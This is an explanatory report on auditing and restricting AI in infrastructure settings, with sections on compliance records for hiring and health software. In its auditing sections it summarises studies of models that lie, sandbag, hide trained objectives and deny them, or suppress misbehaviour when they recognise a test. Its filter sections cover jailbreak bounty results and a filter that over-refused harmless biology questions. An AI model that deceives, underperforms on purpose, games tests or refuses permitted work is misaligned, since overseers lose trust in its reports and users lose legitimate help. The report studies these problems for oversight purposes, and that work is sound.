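Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an AI auditor gains from seeing more of the model, and whether more data or computing power can make up for seeing less. Their auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, which they trained on cases with known answers and tested on new ones.

The researchers tested many combinations of access, data (the number of queries) and computing power (the size of the probe) on three tasks. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's answer. Higher levels added numerical scores and then the model's hidden layers, where it does its intermediate calculations.

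| Task | Models audited | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Data and computing power |
| Detect a swapped answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | Access |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one hidden layer |

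The first task is a typical fairness audit, which estimates the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups on a scale from 0 to 1. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from outputs alone.

In the second task, the developer cheats by returning the model's answer to a different case from the one the auditor asked about. For example, if the auditor asked about a drifting sensor, Eastmere's vendor could return the dose for a normal day. The researchers made the swap hard to spot by choosing a substitute case for which the model's confidence was roughly the same.

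The measure for the last two tasks was AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the probe had access only to the model's final answers, it scored about 0.50 at detecting swaps, however much data or computing power it had. Adding the numerical score and all the hidden layers raised the average to about 0.7, which is still poor.

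An auditor who ran a genuine copy of the model would not need to detect swaps, because the auditor would control the inputs. For this kind of cheating, running the model independently may be more useful than inspecting its hidden layers on the developer's computers.

Lie detection gave a more mixed result. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, the probes scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing on average. Results also varied widely between models. From the text of the replies alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule on access that suits one model may not suit another.

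A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96. If 10 replies in 10,000 are lies, the detector catches 9 of them and also flags 999 honest replies. An auditor would have to check over 100 flagged replies for each lie found.

The larger problem is that the lie-detection probes performed much worse on new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on others. In the training examples, the models lied because their instructions told them to. In one of the new settings, a model pretended not to know something because the user had announced a harmful purpose. The probes may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie as much as the lie itself. When the probes had access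 to hidden layers, more training data made their performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse on average. On one new kind, more access also made performance worse.

An auditor rarely knows in advance how a system will mislead, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to practice. Goyal and her colleagues tested only one family of probes, and other methods might do better. But their probes for the first two tasks could learn from more than 1,000 similar models with known answers. Few auditors have such a set, and Eastmere's auditor has only one dosing system, with no known answers to learn from.

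### Searching for planted faults

In an auditing game, one team hides a fault in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a well-known game in 2025 using a language model with a hidden objective: to exploit flaws in how it was scored during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team that succeeded had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, while the team that could only send queries failed.

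This game is weak evidence for white-box access, though people often cite it. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the query-only team. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, and asking a company for one is different from asking for the other.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blinded game in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability on tests. To show that a model was hiding an ability rather than lacking it, the team that built it had to supply a password that raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on some task. The builders could also include harmless models designed to look suspicious, so an auditor who accused every model would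 do badly. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

Auditing games with human teams are slow, and a team cannot replay one once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses.

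With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and needed no internal access. Tools that used the model's internals did worse, and one meant to steer models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

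Some hidden behaviours were much harder to find than others, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. On the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. Even these figures are generous, because a run counted as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong, and somebody at a real company would have to investigate all ten.

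A study of medical models comes closer to the software at a plant like Eastmere. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made 24 faulty copies. Some copies understated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some predicted a sudden jump in risk that made no medical sense. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times by sending it data on invented patients and studying the predictions.

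GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses involved the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. A conventional program that the researchers wrote found all 24 faults, but they designed it knowing what kinds of fault to look for. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds, so the study doesn't show how well it would find a fault nobody had described.

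False alarms were a bigger problem. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of those described something real but very small in the model. When a model had a planted fault, GPT-6 Astra nearly always listed it first. But it also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted fault, and the first problem listed passed the test in only 6 of them. A manager who acted on the first item of every report would fix many of the real faults but also change several healthy models.

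Eastmere's auditor could use the same method without seeing the dosing software's code, by sending it thousands of invented readings, including some that imitate a sensor drifting low. A simple program could then check each reported problem against the software before an engineer investigated it.

### When an auditor needs to see inside

The case for white-box access is strongest when a developer may be swapping answers during an audit, or when the model itself may be tailoring its outputs to the audit. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that capable models can recognise tests and suppress misbehaviour during them, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model behaves well in real use. It proposes that auditors check the model's internal activity for signs that it can tell a test from real use. Such signs would be a useful warning but not proof of deception, since a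 model might detect that test questions look odd and still answer them normally.

Access to a model's internals adds less when its outputs already show the fault. In an earlier study with simulated patients, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a calculator and had it search small medical networks for a planted relationship. It succeeded in all 12 runs with queries alone and in all 27 runs where it could also read the weights. Without the calculator, it became unreliable on networks of about 3,500 weights, even though it could read them all. The ability to run calculations mattered more than access to the weights.

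Internal tools performed poorly in *AuditBench*, but this is weaker evidence against giving auditors internal access than it seems. An auditor who can see inside a model can still send it queries, so access should not make an auditor with enough time worse. The agent in the study had a fixed budget and wasted some of it on false leads. The internal tools' raw output was also so long and noisy that the researchers had to filter it heavily before the agent could use it. Better tools could change the result. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, but they have released the models and tools for others to test.

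For software like Eastmere's, an auditor should probably ask first for a copy to run independently, freedom to choose the inputs, and the plant's event logs. A dosing model that turns three readings into a number is unlikely to detect that it is being tested. Internal access matters more for a language model that acts as an agent in a control room, because it might behave differently when tested and no auditor could try every situation it will encounter. Even then, a legal right to inspect the weights would be little use to an auditor without the staff, computing power and time to analyse them.

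### From finding faults to preventing accidents

These AI experiments measure whether an auditor can find a fault, not whether auditing an AI system in a plant or power grid reduces accidents. Someone must then report the fault, and someone else must fix it. In the Gujarat study, pollution auditors under the old system reported only a third of the faults they found. If an auditor found 96% of an AI system's faults, as in the stroke study, but reported only a third of them, the regulator would hear about roughly 32%. Nobody knows whether AI auditors would hide as much, but if they did, better detection tools alone would not solve the problem.

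Planted faults also differ from natural ones because researchers have to choose faults they can describe and score, and they usually make them large enough to find. The only misses in the stroke study were on its smallest reversal. Real faults may be smaller still, or may arise from how the software, sensors and staff interact.

A field experiment could measure an outcome more closely related to accidents without waiting for one to happen. Suppose 50 utilities used the same dosing software, and a regulator randomly chose 25 to audit in the first year and audited the rest in the second. If the controllers at each unaudited utility refused an average of four dangerous doses a year and audits halved that number, the researchers would expect about 100 refusals in the unaudited group and 50 in the audited group, a difference that chance would be unlikely to explain. The researchers would have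 to count dangerous doses against a limit set before the trial, because a utility could otherwise reduce its refusals by widening the range of doses its controller accepts.

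## Restricting AI outputs: designs and tests

Restrictions on outputs work during the months it may take for an auditor's report to change anything at a plant. Organisations can limit who receives an output, what it contains, how much a user can obtain, and what it can do to equipment.

### Limits on recipients

Most organisations start by restricting access by role. A power company might let its planning engineers see an AI system's ranking of the weakest substations but hide it from billing staff. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also describes a finer method, in which access depends on the user, the data, the action and the circumstances. An engineer could then open the ranking only while on shift and in the control room. CISA warns that collecting a plant's operating data in one place helps attackers plan a more precise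 attack on its equipment. A ranking of weak substations would also spare attackers from having to find the weak points themselves.

Access restrictions hurt people who need the output in circumstances nobody planned for. If a storm shuts the control room, an engineer working from home can't see the ranking of which substations to protect first. The company can provide an emergency override that opens the ranking and alerts a supervisor, though staff may start using it on ordinary days.

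AI developers do something similar when they offer one model at two levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one such pair. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos, which uses the same underlying model, is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields.

### Limits on content

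A content filter usually relies on a classifier, a smaller AI model trained to recognise hazardous questions or answers. For example, a utility's maintenance assistant could explain how a pressure relief valve works, while a filter blocks instructions for disabling one. When the filter flags a question or answer, the assistant can refuse or pass the question to a weaker model. Anthropic chose the second option for Fable 5, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

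Filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. For example, a technician who services a relief valve may have a good reason to ask how to disable it safely.

### Limits on detail and volume

Some people need an output but not all its detail. The power company could show repair crews a red, amber or green rating for each substation instead of the exact load at which it would fail. The crews would still know where to go first, but an attacker who saw a leaked screen would learn less. A planner choosing which transformer to replace, however, needs the exact figure.

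A rate limit caps the number of requests. If the company has 400 substations and each account can look up 20 a day, one account needs 20 days to copy the whole list, which gives the security team time to notice. Five accounts working together need only four days. A crew restoring power after a storm, however, might reach the limit before noon. Surapani and colleagues list "aggregation bounds", roughly limits on what many permitted actions can add up to, among the main unsolved problems in controlling AI agents.

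### Limits on action

An advice-only system cannot move equipment until a person acts. The one-way data transfer that CISA recommends can enforce this through the network's design. The main drawback is the staff time needed to check recommendations. At 30 seconds for each of the day's 144 recommendations, Eastmere's operators would spend 72 minutes a day on checks.

Eastmere could save time by connecting the AI system to the controller for small dose changes and requiring approval only for large ones. If 5% of recommendations needed approval, operators would see about seven a day and could give each several minutes. But ten small increases can add up to a large one, so the rule would need a cap on the total change over a few hours. Eastmere would also lose the protection of having no connection, which works even when the operator is not paying attention.

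AI agents are harder to restrict because they choose among many tools and often hold credentials of their own. Suppose a contractor asks Eastmere's maintenance agent to widen the controller's fixed band. The contractor has no right to do this, but the agent's credential allows it, so a controller that checks only the credential will accept the change. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a check at each action of whose authority the agent is using and what that person delegated. The check must also cover where an instruction came from, since an agent that reads email may mistake text in a message for its user's request. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that could reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest it later.

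### How well content filters work

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two generations of the company's filter against jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Without a filter, 86% of the jailbreaks in its test succeeded. The older filter cut this to 4.4%, but it refused an extra 0.38% of harmless questions and added 23.7% to computing costs. The newer one refused 0.05% of harmless questions during a month of real use and added about 1% to computing costs.

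The newer filter needs less computing power because it checks most conversations only with a probe, which uses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. Only suspicious conversations go on to a larger classifier.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) tested successive versions of their system by inviting people to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give.

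| Filter | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older: checks question and answer separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Checks the whole exchange together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Adds a cheap first stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the older filter's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare.

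Nobody has found an attack on the final version that works for all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the previous version either, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme that finds no such attack is therefore only weak evidence that a well-funded group with months to spare would also fail.

Developers also report how well a filter stops one known attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak that had led to US export controls on the models "in over 99% of cases". The company knew about this jailbreak when it introduced the classifier, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

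### Who gets turned away

Even a low rate of false refusals affects many people. Suppose 200,000 people each ask an AI service five harmless questions a day. The service also receives 100 hazardous questions a day, and its filter blocks 95 of them. The table compares two false-refusal rates, assuming that false refusals are spread randomly across users.

| | Rate of 0.5% | Rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
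| Harmless questions refused per day | 5,000 | 500 |
| Hazardous questions blocked per day | 95 | 95 |
| Share of refused questions that are hazardous | 1.9% | 16% |
| Users wrongly refused at least once in a day | about 4,950 | about 500 |
| Users wrongly refused at least once in 30 days | about 106,000 | about 14,500 |

At the higher rate, the filter blocks a question from more than half of legitimate users at least once a month. A blocked question is poor evidence of bad intent, because over 98% of blocked questions are harmless. A company that suspended accounts after one blocked question would mostly suspend legitimate users.

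In practice, a filter's wrongful refusals cluster in certain subjects, so its overall error rate can be low even when its rate in one subject is high. If 1% of questions concern biology and the filter wrongly refuses 5% of those and no others, it wrongly refuses only 0.05% of all questions.

The launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 was a more extreme case. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model to everyone else sooner. On average, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. But when seconds0, an outside tester, gave the model 120 exam questions from eight subjects, the filter blocked 43 of them, all in biology, chemistry and medicine. It blocked all 15 questions from high-school biology but only 11 of 15 from virology, and none from computer security. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but it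 is enough to show that the filter responded more to a question's subject than to its danger.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on rules that describe harmless uses in more detail. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. The classifier still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

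Waterworks staff could easily trigger such a filter, because they ask about germs and toxic chemicals every day. If 40 people at Eastmere each asked ten questions a day, a 0.5% rate of wrong refusals would mean two a day. Most would only be annoying, but an operator dealing with a chlorine leak might not have time to rephrase a question. Eastmere should keep its emergency instructions where a chatbot's filter can't block them.

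### What the withheld help is worth

A filter prevents harm only if the blocked answers would have helped someone cause it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus.

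Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The trial was designed for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, although chance could explain this difference. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the AI group. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

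If the true figure were 1.4, a perfect filter would prevent two of every seven successes among novices who use AI, since the other five would have succeeded without it. At 2.6, it would prevent about three in five. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and a chatbot filter would not limit what people can learn there.

The trial took place between June and August 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious user "significant uplift". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version reports that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

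These are the developer's own assessments, and Hong and colleagues found that strong scores on biology tests can overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory. Still, a null result from 2025 is a poor reason to remove filters from the models of late 2026. The trial also tested beginners. Trained biologists may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking the right follow-up questions. Repeating the trial with current models, both filtered and unfiltered, would show what the filters achieve.

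### Whether people catch bad advice

Advice-only designs depend on people rejecting bad advice. The novice trial offers some indirect evidence on whether they do. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were correct about as often, so they were no better at telling whether an answer was correct.

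A control-room operator knows the plant far better than those novices knew biology, but has less time and often has only the information the AI system has. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can miss safety information that the AI missed. False alarms also distract operators and add to their mental load. Suppose a system detects both of the real pump faults in a year and raises one false alarm a week. Only 2 of the year's 54 alarms are real, so an operator who dismisses every alarm will be right 96% of the time.

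Plants can measure how often their operators miss bad recommendations. Eastmere's calculation for the drifting sensor originally assumed a miss rate of one in ten. To test this, a supervisor could insert wrong recommendations into a simulator, or into the live display with the pump on manual control. An operator would have to catch 29 in a row before Eastmere could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 10%. The tests should include night shifts and ordinary workloads, because operators who know they are being watched will probably read more carefully than they would during a normal night shift.

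If the catch rate is low, Eastmere could show operators the second sensor's reading beside each recommendation, or ask them to estimate the dose before they see the AI's figure. Either change would give them something to compare the advice with. Asking them to concentrate harder is unlikely to fix the problem. The fixed band should stay in place whatever the test results are.

### Who gets vetted access

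Models that can find security flaws help both defenders and attackers, so developers have begun to vet users. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its strongest cybersecurity model. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company looked for organisations for which a software attack could be catastrophic, such as power, water and telecoms companies and health-care providers. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Applicants also had to meet its security requirements. SecurityWeek reported that by August 2026 the company was expanding the project alongside US government partners.

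With 200,000 customers, Eastmere would be 500 times too small by that measure. It would probably benefit more if the maker of its control software got access, because one fix could then protect every utility that uses the product.

Smaller organisations can apply to a separate scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says has three levels of access for customers on paid plans. Anthropic lets everyone use its ordinary models to review code, fix known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in their own software. Its filters may interrupt riskier work, such as analysing malware or confirming that a flaw is exploitable, and the programme is for professionals who need to do that work. Anthropic (2026) said in an email about the programme that it blocks some uses, such as developing ransomware, even for approved members, and that members can ask its staff to review a refusal they think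 is mistaken.

In July 2026, Anthropic also required members to let it retain their data. This makes it possible to investigate misuse by someone who passed the identity check or stole a member's account. But a utility that joins leaves a record of its weaknesses on another company's computers.

OpenAI has similar limits. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme restricted one model to verified defenders in April 2026, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its Astra model in September, it planned to limit the strongest cybersecurity features to trusted testers at first. AppSec Santa's author also describes being blocked by Anthropic's filter in the morning and approved by Anthropic's programme the same afternoon.

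Access for biologists has come more slowly. In August 2026, Anthropic was still restricting biology and chemistry researchers to its less capable models, and had just enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos. The programme permits molecular design, among other tasks, so it already provides managed access to biological design. This control depends on the model running on the developer's computers. If a research group publishes a specialised design tool for anyone to download, nobody can check who uses it.

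### The cryptography findings

Developers can also restrict what they publish about a model's discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and exact timelines. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

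The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which NIST designed to resist quantum computers. They plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company seems to publish such results when they are mainly of scientific interest and withhold them when they could endanger working systems, which is a sensible distinction.

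The secrecy still makes infrastructure harder to protect. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the statement names no affected algorithm. Suppose a water company has 300 remote pumping stations, and 30 of them use a weak method to check that commands are genuine. If the company knew which method was weak, it could replace it at those 30 stations first. Since it doesn't, it has to treat all 300 as suspect, and updating the equipment at some of them may require a site visit.

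The official warnings to operators were also inconsistent. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency described the discoveries as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but the same day it and two other agencies reported in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Still, naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look, and every operator needs the same fix, which is to move to the new standards. Withholding the name is therefore easier to justify than if operators needed different fixes, but it becomes harder to justify the longer they have to choose what to replace first without knowing the name.

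### Defenders, open models and gatekeepers

Critics object that restrictions shut out defenders and researchers, who are more likely than criminals to follow the rules. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, replies that Anthropic would never have released the unfiltered model to everyone, so without filters people would have had only the weaker model, instead of getting it for about 5% of their questions. This is a good answer for most users, but not for a biologist whose questions nearly all went to the weaker model. CyberScoop notes that the weaker model was still impressive for cybersecurity work, although Anthropic had described it as generally much less capable than Mythos Preview.

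Anthropic has tried to meet the objection by widening access. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and a service in which business customers can have Mythos scan their code and suggest fixes. That service also restricts outputs, because customers get the results of the scan without unrestricted use of the model. This may be enough for a utility that only wants to fix its own software, but it would not help researchers who need to explore methods that the service doesn't offer.

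Another objection is that these limits do not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can remove the filter from such a model, and the developer cannot withdraw access later. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI concede the broader point that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Restrictions on a developer's own models can therefore delay harm but not permanently prevent it, and the delay is useful only if defenders use it to repair their systems.

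The objection applies less to restrictions a plant puts on its own equipment. A one-way link and Eastmere's fixed band work as well against a downloaded model as against a commercial one. An operator who can adopt only a few restrictions should start with these, because they do not depend on what AI companies or attackers do.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI companies become gatekeepers. The Rupture Brief argues that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The same companies decide which security researchers may use their best models, and a user who disputes a refusal appeals to the company that made it. Both were preparing to go public in September 2026, so they had commercial reasons to favour large customers and avoid embarrassing incidents.

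The companies reply that they work with the government and that somebody has to decide quickly. That justifies an emergency decision better than a permanent system. Outsiders could check the system more easily if the companies published how many people apply, how many they reject and why, and how long a decision takes. An independent body could hear appeals, and an auditor could submit test applications from small and large utilities to see whether the companies treat them alike.

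## Compliance records where audits or hazard logs are mandatory

Researchers have studied compliance with three laws that require outside audits or hazard logs. New York City requires audits of hiring software, but few employers posted one, and nobody can tell how many should have. The National Health Service (NHS) in England requires safety documents for health software, but most NHS software lacked them. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Nearly all the platforms published their audits, but researchers found many of them shallow.

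### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions only if it has had a bias audit and they notify candidates. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

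The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups. If the tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and deserves a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

Hiring tools don't threaten public safety, but few laws requiring outside audits of AI have been in force as long as New York City's law on these tools. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search in autumn 2023 by 155 students, who looked for the required documents as a job seeker would and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

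These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of this, so two companies with identical software can reach opposite answers. A missing audit may therefore mean that an employer is ignoring the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool is exempt. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

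Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law doesn't cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. A similar exemption for infrastructure would apply to Eastmere, because an operator officially decides every dose, even if they give it little thought.

The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the students collected were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. Posting a low ratio gives useful evidence to anyone suing the employer for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for not posting, which is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

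Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) collected the 116 New York City audits they could find up to November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says over 98% use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. The researchers knew of no public archive kept by the city, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

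Many of the audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which could change the results. Suppose a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants don't report their sex, and the tool advances 20 of them. If all 100 were women, the true ratio would be 0.73. Gerchick and her colleagues found that most audits reported ratios that met the rule of thumb, but that including the applicants with missing data could often have lowered the ratio below it.

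### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The city department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though both were available.

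Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Some disagreement is to be expected because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But differences of interpretation alone seem unlikely to explain a gap of 1 to 17.

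The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so they were probably more willing to comply than employers that had published none.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and received very few. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is not very reassuring, because 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. On one call, staff told the caller to complain to the employer. Job applicants may also not know that software rejected them.

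The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full. Citing limited resources, it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. That may change, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more money and staff and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The record so far comes from a period of weak enforcement, and a determined regulator might get much better results from the same law.

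Infrastructure also differs from hiring in ways that could help compliance. There are few water and power companies, and most already deal with inspectors. A water utility suffers from its own dosing errors, whereas an employer may never learn about the good candidates its software rejected. However, an auditor of hiring software can compare selection rates across thousands of applicants, while an infrastructure auditor has no such data on an accident expected once in 500 years. The problem of companies exempting themselves applies more directly to infrastructure, because whether the EU AI Act treats a system as a safety component depends partly on the purpose its provider declares.

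### Safety documents for health software in England

The NHS record is more directly relevant because hospitals are critical infrastructure and the required documents include hazard logs. Two legally binding standards apply to health software, including AI. DCB0129 covers manufacturers and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy their products. Each requires a clinician trained in digital safety to prepare a clinical safety case based on the hazard log.

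*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, explains that a clinical safety case concerns use in a particular clinical setting. So a manufacturer can give every customer the same document, but each hospital must also write its own. At Eastmere, the missing second sensor would appear in the deployer's document.

No central body monitors compliance. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. Of these, 204 replied and 178 said how many products they used, giving a total of 14,747 deployments. A product in use at ten hospitals counts as ten deployments. The table shows which documents the organisations held for the deployments on which they gave the relevant data.

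| Documents held | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions. On average, an organisation held both documents for 34.7% of its products. The share across all deployments was half that, so organisations with many products must generally have done worse. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, including one with 50 products, and 16 had no documents for any of their products.

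Some of the replies suggest why. One organisation applied the standards only to its "five core EPR [electronic patient record] systems". Another expected suppliers to provide the manufacturer's document by default, but did not ask for it during procurement or record it. A third reviewed older software only after a serious incident or when the software underwent development. Hospital trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 products, probably because they interpreted the standards differently and varied in size.

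Oskrochi and colleagues treat a missing document as a missing risk assessment, but their data don't show that the assessment was never done. A manufacturer may have written a safety case that the hospital never requested. Still, a hospital without the document can't use it to find out which hazards the manufacturer expects staff to control.

The 17.3% figure could also overstate good practice, because the researchers counted documents without checking their quality. They note that some safety cases are barely altered templates or copies from another hospital. The clinicians responsible for them typically receive only 9 to 12 hours of training. The organisations that could give no figures may perform even worse, since some said they had no central register of clinical systems.

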